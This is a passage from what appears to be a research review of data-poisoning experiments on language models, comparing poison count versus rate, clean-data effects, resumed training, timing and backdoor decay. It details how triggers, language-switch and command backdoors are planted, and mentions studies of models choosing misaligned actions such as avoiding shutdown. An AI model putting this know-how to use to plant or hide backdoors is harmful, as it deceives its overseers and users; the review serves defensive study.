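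p(continuation | context) = [(1 − ε) × C(context, continuation) + ε × Q(context, continuation)] / [(1 − ε) × C(context) + ε × Q(context)]

where C is a frequency in the clean data and Q a frequency in the poison. If the context contains a trigger that never occurs in clean text, both C terms are zero, ε cancels, and the model copies the poison however rare it is. Clean data can't outvote the poison because it has nothing to say about that context. It can only make the model forget, or use up capacity that the rule would need.

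An untriggered bias is different because clean data does cover the subject. If a corpus holds 10,000 clean comparisons of two brands and an attacker adds 1,000 biased ones, about 9% of the comparisons the ideal model learns from are poisoned. In a corpus ten times as large, with 100,000 clean comparisons, the same 1,000 documents make up about 1%. The effect therefore depends on the poison's share of the text on that subject, which can be far higher than its share of the corpus.

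The poison's share of the data matters most clearly for overall damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with varying amounts of random poison, at higher rates than a backdoor needs, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poison rate. Both C and the exponent a rose with model size and drifted during training, so the damage from a given rate also depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

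The exponent turned out not to be a whole number, which Halder and colleagues prove is surprising if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate ε. In that case, a small amount of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance, which gives an exponent of 2. Cutting the poison rate tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. With an exponent of 0.5, the same cut would reduce the damage only about threefold, so a little poison would do relatively much more harm. Halder and colleagues show that fractional exponents can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in the data, and they hypothesize that this happens in language models.

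By the argument above, the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted should depend more on the poison's share of the data than on its count. Their published results provide a test because their corpora grew with model size, so some models with very different poison rates received nearly the same number of poison tokens. The table pairs these models.

| Poison tokens | Model | Poison rate | Shift towards the attacker's brand, before SFT |
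|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Within each pair, the poisoning rate differs tenfold, but the shift changes by at most 4.8 points, or about three of the 60 test questions. At a fixed rate of 0.001%, the shift nearly quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest. The number of poison documents therefore explains these results far better than their share of the data does, and does so for a behaviour without a trigger. This independently supports Souly's finding but has the same weakness, because in every pair the model with more clean data is also about ten times larger. The theoretical argument may also fail here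 simply because the web text in these small corpora seldom compares the two brands in the terms the test used.

Wei and colleagues began to compare rules with strings by also training models on 100 billion tokens in which each biography appeared in several paraphrases instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than its exact-copy counterpart at supplying personal details when given only a name. It had learned the facts in a form it could use elsewhere, whereas exact copies taught more of the wording. But when the test questions were paraphrased in training, the model still failed on the original versions. The team trained the paraphrase models at only one corpus size, so the suite can't show whether a fact seen in many wordings fades more slowly under dilution than a fixed text does. That comparison would bear on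 Souly's result more directly than anything in the published suite.

### Does 250 hold for harder behaviours?

Other researchers have begun to use 250 documents as a general threshold. Graf and colleagues, for example, take it as the target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach. Anthropic, the source of the number, was more careful, writing when it announced the result that it is "still unclear if this pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise accepts that the experiment makes data poisoning more plausible, but argues that making a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

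The closest thing to a replication with a harder behaviour is by Hu and colleagues, who planted an attacker's command in a command-line agent. In supplementary runs, they gave each model its own roughly Chinchilla-optimal corpus and a fixed number of poison documents, much as Souly and colleagues had. The table gives pass@32 for the rare-string trigger after all post-training.

| Poison documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
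|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | not run | not run | 20.0% |

The trigger that occurs naturally in user requests worked much better at high rates, but with 250 documents it also scored 0.0% at all three sizes. This shows that 250 documents are not enough for some behaviours, and for this one even 2,500 had almost no effect.

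Some of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. Hu's documents average about 200 tokens, an eighth of the length of Souly's, so it takes about 2,100 of them to match the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250. The row for 2,500 documents is therefore the fairer comparison, and it still shows almost no effect. Souly and colleagues did not compare short documents with long ones, so their results leave open whether a model responds to the number of documents, the number of tokens or the number of times the trigger appears.

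The timing of the test explains more of the difference in results. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish directly after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested for the command after SFT, DPO and RL. A score of zero after post-training could mean that 250 documents failed to teach the rule or that post-training removed it. Scores from directly after pretraining can't settle which, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format.

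The table can hardly show whether count or rate matters. The same 50,000 poison documents scored 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% as the corpus grew, a pattern that fits neither a dependence on count alone nor a dependence on rate alone. Each cell is a single run, and Hu's repeated runs varied widely. In the 4-billion-parameter model at a 0.1% rate, three seeds ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and the sweep to lower rates starts from the highest of the three. At 1.7 billion parameters, the single run with 50,000 documents scored higher than all three runs with about 500,000 documents in a larger corpus, which ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. The extra poison is unlikely to have weakened the attack by itself, but the longer training on clean data may have, or the difference may be chance.

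### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can sometimes make poison work, although the discussion so far has assumed that it can only weaken poison or leave it alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found such cases in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, in reply to requests from a user with a particular first name. The lists contain no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The model trained on this mixture answered in German for 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned the name, and for none that did not.

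Training on the poison alone for as many steps still gave 0%, so the extra training steps don't explain this. Twenty times as much poison without clean data gave at most 4%, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the 0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples and the mix varied, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and vanished when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

The explanation they propose is about credit. In the poison alone, the first name and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with answering in German. It attributes the German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary question doesn't contain the task. Clean number lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name. They put this into a simple regression model in which the share of the trait that the student shows is

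L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poison and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poison examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, and adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

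As n꜀ grows without limit, the last term disappears and L depends only on nₚ. In this model, when there is enough matching clean data, the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poison examples and not on their share of the data, which is the pattern Souly and colleagues observed. Their poison documents opened with ordinary prose, so almost everything else in a pretraining corpus could serve as the matching clean data. This link is a conjecture, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and did not test pretraining.

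The experiments match the model in two other respects. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poison examples before it learned anything, so there was a minimum count. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%, so the kind of clean data matters as well as its amount. The effect also appears with data other than number lists. With 600 examples that used outdated bird names, at most 10% of the model's replies to the trigger took on a nineteenth-century persona. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised this to 72%. In a test closer to safety, a model trained only on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% when those examples made up a fifth of the data.

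The regression model fails at extreme dilution. When training batches contained fewer than one poison example on average, adding clean data weakened the effect again. Pretraining poison is far more dilute than that. With batches of two million tokens, Souly's 13-billion-parameter model would have trained on a poison document about once every 500 steps. Clarke and colleagues also list earlier fine-tuning studies in which clean data weakened the poison. In one, a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

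The result of a cheap test can depend on what the poison is mixed with. Training a model on the poison alone, or on poison padded with unrelated text, can make an attack look ineffective when the same documents would succeed in a realistic corpus.

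## Can training be resumed from a checkpoint instead of run from the start?

In continued pretraining, researchers resume from a checkpoint and mix the poison into the corpus that the model was already training on, which avoids the problem of unrealistic clean data. It also takes far less compute than a full run. Pythia-6.9B's original pretraining run took 143,000 steps, and Souly and colleagues resumed it with poison for at most 300 steps, about 0.2% of the total. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 300 steps take about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 60% of what a Chinchilla-optimal run takes at 600 million parameters. But 300 steps are too few to space the poison out as a real run would, which causes most of the method's weaknesses.

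### The Pythia experiments step by step

Souly and colleagues started from the checkpoint at step 71,000, halfway through the run. Each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), so by then the model had trained on about 149 billion tokens. That is 22 per parameter, which is about the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its size. They loaded the optimiser state along with the weights and kept nearly all the original settings, including the batch size, although in some tests they kept the learning rate fixed.

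The researchers made the poison from 2,048-token passages in a held-out part of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. They inserted the trigger at a random position in each passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, so most of each poisoned sequence was still ordinary English. They then put poisoned sequences into some of the batches and resumed training.

Here the attack success rate was the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched to German. Clean accuracy was the share of ordinary prompts on which it did not switch, and near-trigger accuracy was the same measure for prompts containing a string that looked like the trigger.

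Loading the optimiser state matters because the first few batches have an unduly large effect if its running averages start from scratch. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) also resumed Pythia runs in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. In some tests, they dealt with this problem by training a fresh optimiser on a million clean examples before adding the strings they wanted to study. A researcher who starts with a fresh optimiser and puts poison in the first batch will probably overestimate how quickly the model learns it.

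Resumed training can also provide a control without an extra training run. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general recipe. Researchers take the exact batches that a developer used between two published checkpoints, edit the documents that might cause a behaviour, and retrain on the edited batches from the earlier checkpoint. They then compare the result with the later published checkpoint, which serves as the clean baseline.

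### Density and frequency

Souly and colleagues varied the density and frequency of poison in the mixture. Density is the share of sequences in a poisoned batch that contain poison, which they set at 10%, 25% or 50%. Frequency is how often a poisoned batch appears, which was every step, every second step or every fifth step. The table shows roughly how many poisoned sequences each combination produces in 100 steps.

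| Density | Every step | Every second step | Every fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 102 sequences) | 10,240 | 5,120 | 2,048 |
| 25% (256 sequences) | 25,600 | 12,800 | 5,120 |
| 50% (512 sequences) | 51,200 | 25,600 | 10,240 |

Some combinations deliver the same amount of poison over different numbers of batches. For example, the model can train on 10,240 poisoned sequences over 100 batches or over 20.

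The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences whether the poisoned batches came at every step or had four clean ones between them. With denser batches, the model learned the backdoor in slightly fewer steps but needed more poisoned sequences in total.

Their guess is that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. The gradient for a batch, the calculated direction for reducing the error, is an average over its sequences, so if a share d of them is poisoned,

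batch gradient = d × (average poison gradient) + (1 − d) × (average clean gradient)

All 512 poisoned sequences in a dense batch are processed with the same model weights, and their gradients point in much the same direction, so most of them repeat a correction that the others already supply. The optimiser also scales its updates by the size of recent gradients, so five times as much poison in a batch doesn't necessarily move the model five times as far. Training can correct any remaining error only at the next step. This explanation is plausible, but Souly and colleagues left it for further study. They also note that the effect appears only when batches contain many poisoned sequences, which they don't expect in a realistic attack.

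In a real run of 143,000 steps, 250 poison documents at random positions would appear about once every 570 steps, with roughly an 80% chance that no two would share a batch. Even at Zhang's poison rate of 0.1%, a batch of two million tokens would hold about 2,000 poison tokens, little more than one document of the length used in the 72-model experiment. A resumed run of 300 steps with the 250 documents' average spacing would contain no poison more often than not.

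Packing the poison into a short run distorts the estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, in two opposite ways. If poison works better when spread over separate gradient steps, dense batches overstate the number, because nearly every poisoned document in a real run gets its own step. In a separate test with batches made entirely of poison, the model learned a strong backdoor after four steps, or about 4,100 poisoned sequences. That is 16 times the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in models trained from scratch, although the behaviours and learning rates differ. But the density tests also make an attack look easier than it is, because they gave the model at most four clean steps in which to forget each poisoned document, while a real run gives it hundreds. These experiments can't show which distortion is larger.

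Resumed runs are weak evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues varied the overall share of poison from 5% down to 0.1%, and success depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on. But even at 0.1%, about one sequence in 1,000 was poisoned, whereas 250 poisoned documents in a full Pythia run would be about one in 600,000.

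Poison density may also affect the backdoor's precision. The mixed batches produced backdoors that left clean and near-trigger accuracy intact. With batches made entirely of poison, clean accuracy held up, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat before recovering quickly in further clean training. A likely reason is that clean sequences teach the model when not to switch language.

### Invented facts and strings

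Researchers who study how models learn facts have inserted text into resumed runs at more realistic densities. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed OLMo models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, restoring the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. Every 100 steps they replaced part of a batch with invented passages, such as an account of a government of Mars, each short enough to fit into one of the batch's 2,048 sequences. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, some in paraphrases, and some only once. Training then continued on clean data.

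Chang and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to a key phrase from each passage. It jumped after each exposure and then declined, so the model learned a fact only when the gains built up faster than they faded. They infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. If backdoors behave the same way, the threshold for the gibberish rule must be fairly long, because a 13-billion-parameter model learned it from about one document per billion tokens.

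Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the model learn more from each exposure but forget faster. The estimated number of tokens before it completely forgot a fact fell by a factor of dozens. A researcher who resumes a run with smaller batches to save memory may therefore make a planted behaviour look easier to teach and less durable than it would be in the original run.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect with a single exposure. They put one passage into the first batch of a resumed run and measured the longest stretch that the model could then reproduce. Pythia-6.9B reproduced at most about 12 tokens with batches of 128 sequences, and fewer with larger batches. The 12-token figure is probably too high, because these runs used a fresh optimiser. When the researchers shuffled the words of a passage, the model could reproduce only about five tokens.

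The starting checkpoint can also matter, depending on what the researchers plant. Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorised longer passages from the same number of exposures. Chang and colleagues measured how much each exposure raised the probability of a fact. They found that later checkpoints learned no more than earlier ones, although the 7-billion-parameter model learned more than the 1-billion-parameter one.

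One difficulty is that a mature model already knows a great deal. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) accounts for this in its continued-pretraining data, a set of fictional biographies, by separating facts related to what the model knows from completely new ones. False facts are harder still to teach, because they compete with true ones the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), continued pretraining with 90% or 100% poison reversed the model's answers to most questions. With 50% poison the answers shifted less and later, and with 10% on average they did not reverse. Yet 10% is ten thousand times the 0.001% poison rate at which Graf's largest model, poisoned from the start, shifted 11 points towards an attacker's brand. The measures differ, but an untrained model may well be much easier to influence.

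Teaching a mature model new facts is difficult even for its developers. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter model recalled only 62.7% of the facts in a set of encyclopaedia-style documents after continued pretraining, despite sophisticated methods of varying the text. Poison may therefore fail in a resumed run for reasons that would not apply if the model had seen it from the start.

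### Fine-tuning a finished model

Fine-tuning costs even less. In the sleeper agents study, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Claude model to produce a hostile phrase or write insecure code when its input contained a trigger. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. The experiment showed that a capable model can have such a backdoor, but it could not show how many documents scattered through pretraining would create one, because the researchers put the backdoor directly into a model that could already write code and follow instructions.

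Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned data. If that also holds in pretraining, the larger models' greater susceptibility probably offset some dilution by clean data in the 72-model experiment, where the poison count was nearly constant.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the number of poison examples needed barely changed as the clean data grew a hundredfold. But this kind of test can distort the mix of data the model sees. Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, and for every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, they included one without the trigger and with a refusal, so the model saw equal numbers of examples and counterexamples. An attacker who plants text on the web can't make the rest of the corpus supply matching counterexamples.

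The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service with a batch size of one. Each poison example therefore determined a whole training step, whereas a document in a Pythia batch shares its step with about a thousand other sequences. The learning rate also makes these results hard to convert into pretraining numbers. It strongly affected the number of poison examples needed, but the service lets users adjust it only as a multiple of a default, and OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method.

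Unlike the resumed Pythia runs, these runs could include as many clean steps between exposures as a full pretraining run. With 50 to 90 poison examples among 100,000, GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,100 to 2,000 steps between poison examples, compared with 570 in a full Pythia run with 250 poison documents, and the backdoor still built up. But the clean data in those steps consisted of short questions and answers from two datasets, which Souly and colleagues acknowledge are much less diverse than pretraining text. Two thousand short answers also contain much less text for the model to learn from than 570 batches of two million tokens.

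A short fine-tuning run can also change the model in other ways. After Llama trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, its score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 95% to 75%. When none of the examples were poisoned, it fell to 50%. Some of the loss came from the answer format, since the training examples included no multiple-choice questions. The scores are also imprecise because each test used only 100 questions. In the resumed Pythia run, by contrast, the clean and poisoned models scored within one point of each other on every benchmark.

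Synthetic-document fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to the format of pretraining. A language model writes many documents that treat an invented claim as true, and researchers fine-tune another model to predict their text token by token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapts the method, starting from 11 key facts and generating 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type, and one to ten documents per idea. If every number from one to ten is equally likely, that makes about 180,000 documents, or about 720 times the 250 in the pretraining experiment.

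The model trains on these documents once, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that training adjusts while leaving the original ones fixed. The documents vary in style much more than question-and-answer pairs would, but they all concern the same invented situation and aren't mixed with ordinary text. This method is good for studying how a model behaves once it holds a belief, but it can't be used to measure how little text would teach that belief during pretraining.

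*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) imitates the original corpus more closely by training base Pythia models on synthetic documents written in the style of five parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia and medical abstracts, and packed into sequences of the same length as in pretraining. Each document presents the belief, for example that bears are the best-loved animal, only as background knowledge. About 8,000 documents for each animal remained after filtering. The belief is still far more concentrated than it would be in a real corpus.

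Fine-tuning can at least suggest which kinds of poison to test. Hu and colleagues based their more successful poison documents on synthetic-document fine-tuning. These documents state in ordinary prose what should happen when the trigger appears.

The table compares what each method preserves.

| Method | Poison in a training step | Learning rate | Surrounding data | What the model already knows |
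|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pythia run with 250 documents | One document, about every 570 steps | Whole schedule | Whole corpus | Nothing at first, then increasingly more |
| Resumed Pythia, Souly and colleagues | 102 to 512 of 1,024 sequences in the density tests | Close to the original, or fixed | Original corpus | Half a training run |
| Resumed OLMo, Chang and colleagues | One short passage per fact, every 100 steps | Original schedule | Original corpus | 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens of text |
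| Fine-tuned Llama, Souly and colleagues | Usually a few examples at most, in a batch of 32 | Chosen by the researchers | Instructions and refusals | A finished assistant's skills |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues | One example, filling the batch | Multiple of an undisclosed default | Short questions and answers | A finished assistant's skills |
| Synthetic-document fine-tuning | Every document | Chosen by the researchers | None | Everything learned before fine-tuning |

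### Comparing resumed and full training directly

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put similar synthetic documents into both full and resumed runs, but studied general tendencies, not backdoors. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, adding documents in which AI systems behave well or badly. They gave the models scenarios with two actions and measured how often the models chose the misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown.

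In one design, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data throughout training, or 5.5 billion tokens. In another, the researchers finished pretraining a model on clean data, then continued for another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. A full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common data-centre chip, so the extra billion tokens would have taken under 40 hours at the same speed.

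Documents about well-behaved AI had similar effects after post-training whether they were added throughout pretraining or only in continued pretraining. The first model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%, though the second had a tenth as much synthetic data. Before post-training, late insertion had the larger effect. This suggests that a resumed run can make a given amount of text seem to have more effect than it would if spread through pretraining. How much more is unclear, because the full run may have had far more synthetic text than it needed, and Tice and colleagues did not train several seeds.

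Documents about badly behaved AI are more relevant to poisoning, and for these the two kinds of experiment gave opposite results. When the documents were spread throughout a full run, they raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after post-training the model was less misaligned than the clean baseline. Inserting them late, in a resumed run, could produce an increase that lasted through post-training. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments might therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether such text does lasting harm, depending on which one they ran.

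Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, use continued pretraining only as a preliminary test. Before combining ten experiments in one full run, they resumed training from a checkpoint for a few steps with about 1% of the data replaced, to see whether the experiments would affect one another's results. They considered the test suitable for nine of the ten, including one that repeats Zhang's poisoning attacks. The exception measures whether a model can complete passages it has never seen in full.

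Training from scratch and resuming from a checkpoint have not yet been directly compared on the same backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted gibberish in the models they trained from scratch and the language switch in the ones they resumed. A small model would be enough for the comparison. Researchers could train a 600-million-parameter model with 250 poison documents spread through its corpus, resume a clean copy from the halfway point with the same documents packed into 300 steps, and repeat both with several seeds.

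## Does it matter when in training the poison appears?

A poison document's effect on the finished model can depend on when in training it appears. Later clean data can overwrite what the model learned from the document, so the effect of an early document has more time to fade. The learning rate, which scales each document's effect, also changes during training. The model changes too. A new model cannot connect a trigger with German text because it does not know any German yet, while a mature one may have behaviors that are harder to change.

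As a rough sketch, the contribution of a document seen at step i is

effect on the finished model ≈ learning rate at i × readiness to learn at i × share that survives from i to the end

The three factors are not independent, since a high learning rate also helps later clean data overwrite the poison. The learning rate can vary a lot during training. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues raised it to 4 × 10⁻⁴ at the start and then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. By the standard formula, it was about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ a quarter of the way through training, 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ at the middle and 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ at three quarters.

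### Scattered or bunched

Most poisoning studies place the poisoned documents at random throughout the corpus. Hu and colleagues, for example, say random placement is their only assumption about how these documents enter the data.

Random placement also makes it very likely that some of the poison appears near the end of training. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random positions, the clean stretch after the last one averages 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%. About 25 fall in the last tenth of training.

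A successful attack with scattered poison therefore can't show which documents caused the backdoor. All 250 contribute if backdoors fade slowly, but if they fade quickly, the last few dozen may matter most, and an attacker whose documents all landed early would fail with the same poison count. The clean stretch also grows with the length of the run. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, 0.4% is about 80 billion tokens, far more than any published test of how pretraining backdoors fade has covered.

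Researchers who don't scatter the poison randomly through training can confuse timing with dose. In *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares planted backdoors in two models of DNA sequences, with 100 million and 800 million parameters, making the poison denser as training went on. No backdoor appeared until poison made up about 0.35% of everything the model had seen, and the easiest one passed 80% success at about 0.6%. By then the poison was also at its densest and most recent, so scattering the same total at random might have given a different threshold.

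### Ten poisoned batches at three points

Souly and colleagues tested how readily a model learns a backdoor at different stages of training by resuming Pythia-6.9B from checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000. From each one, they trained on ten fully poisoned batches for the language-switching backdoor. The last checkpoint had been trained on about 298 billion tokens, four times as many as the first. To isolate the effect of the additional clean data, they resumed all three at the low learning rate that the original schedule reached at step 142,000.

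All three models switched to German reliably after about four batches. Runs with three seeds gave similar results. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Pythia results has no term for the amount of clean data already seen:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

If β counts poisoned batches, which is the reading that fits the experiment, the formula gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four.

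They then repeated the test with the learning rate that the original run had used at each checkpoint. The model still learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of batches, but the results were noisier at step 35,000, where the rate was higher. This is a little surprising, because in fine-tuning a higher rate reduced the number of poison examples needed. Perhaps four full batches contain so much poison that the rate hardly matters.

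The same excess could hide differences in readiness between checkpoints. If one checkpoint needed 100 poisoned sequences and another needed 400, both would have received enough within the first batch of 1,024, and their success rates after each batch might have looked much alike. The earliest checkpoint was also a quarter of the way through the run, when the model already wrote fluent text, so the experiment gives no information about the first 35,000 steps, when readiness probably changes most.

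### How fast does a backdoor fade?

To measure how much of a backdoor survives, Souly and colleagues kept training some of the poisoned models on clean data. They trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones, which completed Pythia's original schedule. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly logarithmically, and the attack still worked somewhat at the end.

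A logarithmic decline loses the same amount each time the number of steps grows tenfold, so most of the loss comes early. A backdoor planted at step 35,000 would still have 108,000 clean steps ahead of it. Suppose success fell from 100% to 70% over the first 1,000 of them. A logarithmic curve would lose 10 points per tenfold increase, leaving about 50% at the end of the run. An exponential curve would lose 30% of what remained every thousand steps, leaving practically nothing. The observed curve looks more logarithmic, but 995 steps are too few to establish its shape over a period a hundred times longer.

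The learning rate also makes this test hard to interpret, because those 995 steps came at the end of the schedule, where the rate is lowest and clean data changes the model least. Most of the clean training after an early backdoor would happen at higher rates, which could erase the backdoor faster than this test suggests. But the model would also have learned the backdoor at a higher rate, so the test does not give a clear lower or upper bound on how long an early backdoor would last.

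Backdoors that look equally strong can also fade differently. In a second set of runs, Souly and colleagues planted the same behaviour from the halfway checkpoint with three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, then switched to clean training once the success rate reached about 100%. They followed these models for at least 1,700 steps, and some for around 3,000. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. So a success rate measured just after poisoning, or even a thousand steps later, is a poor guide to the rate at the end of a long run. Because they tested only three mixtures, they declined to say what makes a backdoor last.

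A short clean follow-up can still be useful as a control. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues used continued pretraining to plant up to eight backdoors in models from three families. They then trained each model for 20 steps on data that included one trigger followed by ordinary text. About 1% of the sequences contained the trigger, roughly 200 in total, and this was enough to suppress that backdoor and sometimes others. A control run of 20 steps on text without triggers left the backdoors intact. This rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause, which is all Bouger and colleagues needed the control to do. But 20 steps were about 84 million tokens, so the control provides almost no evidence about whether backdoors persist through a pretraining run.

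The comparison suggests that the content of later data matters as well as its amount. A few hundred sequences that contradict the backdoor weakened it more than 20 unrelated batches did. If an attacker picks a trigger that also occurs in ordinary text, such contradictions would appear throughout training.

### Poison at the start or end of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test many positions for the poison. Souly and colleagues tested a harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the poison at the start of the data, at the end, or spread evenly throughout. Spreading it evenly worked best. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean instructions that followed eroded the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, or about 3,100 steps at their batch size of 32, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero however many poison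 examples the model had seen.

Poison at the end of training worked about as well as poison spread evenly through it if there were at least 100 poison examples and the learning rate was constant. When the researchers lowered the rate steadily over the run, poison at the end failed. If 100 poison examples and 100 matching refusals came at the end of 10,000 examples, they would make up the last 2% of the run. If the schedule ends at zero, the learning rate over that 2% would average about 1% of its starting value.

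Pretraining schedules usually lower the learning rate less sharply. Hubble's learning rate ends at a tenth of its maximum, and the Pythia checkpoint at step 142,000 learned the backdoor from four batches at nearly the lowest rate of its run. The failure in fine-tuning therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that poison late in pretraining is harmless.

In an exception to the general pattern, twenty poison examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even though poison at the end leaves the model no time to forget it. Souly and colleagues infer that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn, but did not completely remove one that the model had already learned. When the poison came last, the model needed fewer poison examples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000, which supports this inference. The researchers have no good explanation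 for the effect, but guess that the clean training moved the weights to a place from which the behaviour is harder to reach.

This is a real change in how easily the model can be poisoned, and the pretraining checkpoints showed no such change. However, the fine-tuning test could detect the difference between 20 and 100 examples, while the pretraining test added poison 1,024 sequences at a time. A late checkpoint could still be harder to poison with a few scattered documents than an early one.

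### Text inserted in one quarter of a run

The longest controlled test of forgetting in pretraining comes from the Hubble suite, although it concerns memorised text rather than backdoors. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, or 48,000 steps. One model saw the inserted passages, biographies and test questions only in the first half of training, and another saw them only in the second half. The other four each saw them in only one quarter.

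When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised the inserted texts. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained with insertions throughout. The researchers also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps on texts inserted 256 times. In all four runs where insertions were limited to one quarter of training, memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined.

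Placing the texts in the last quarter of training worked best, even though the learning rate there averaged about a seventh of its first-quarter value. In this experiment, recency mattered more than the learning rate. Packing the texts into one quarter also made them about four times as dense as in the ordinary model. That may have helped the late group, but the model that saw them in the first quarter forgot them despite the same density.

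Wei and colleagues had removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus, so the clean data did not correct the inserted texts, but the model still forgot them. A backdoor could therefore fade even if clean text never contains its trigger. It may fade more slowly than a biography, though, because it is simpler to store.

The table compares the clean stretches in these experiments with the one that an early backdoor would face.

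| Planted behaviour | When | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoors, Bouger and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 20 steps, 84 million tokens | No decline |
| Language switch, Souly and colleagues | Step 142,000 of Pythia | 995 steps, 2.1 billion tokens | Slow decline |
| Language switch, Souly and colleagues | Step 71,000 of Pythia | Up to about 3,000 steps, 6.3 billion tokens | Decline varied with the mixture |
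| Harmful compliance, Souly and colleagues | Start of fine-tuning | 100,000 short examples | Almost gone |
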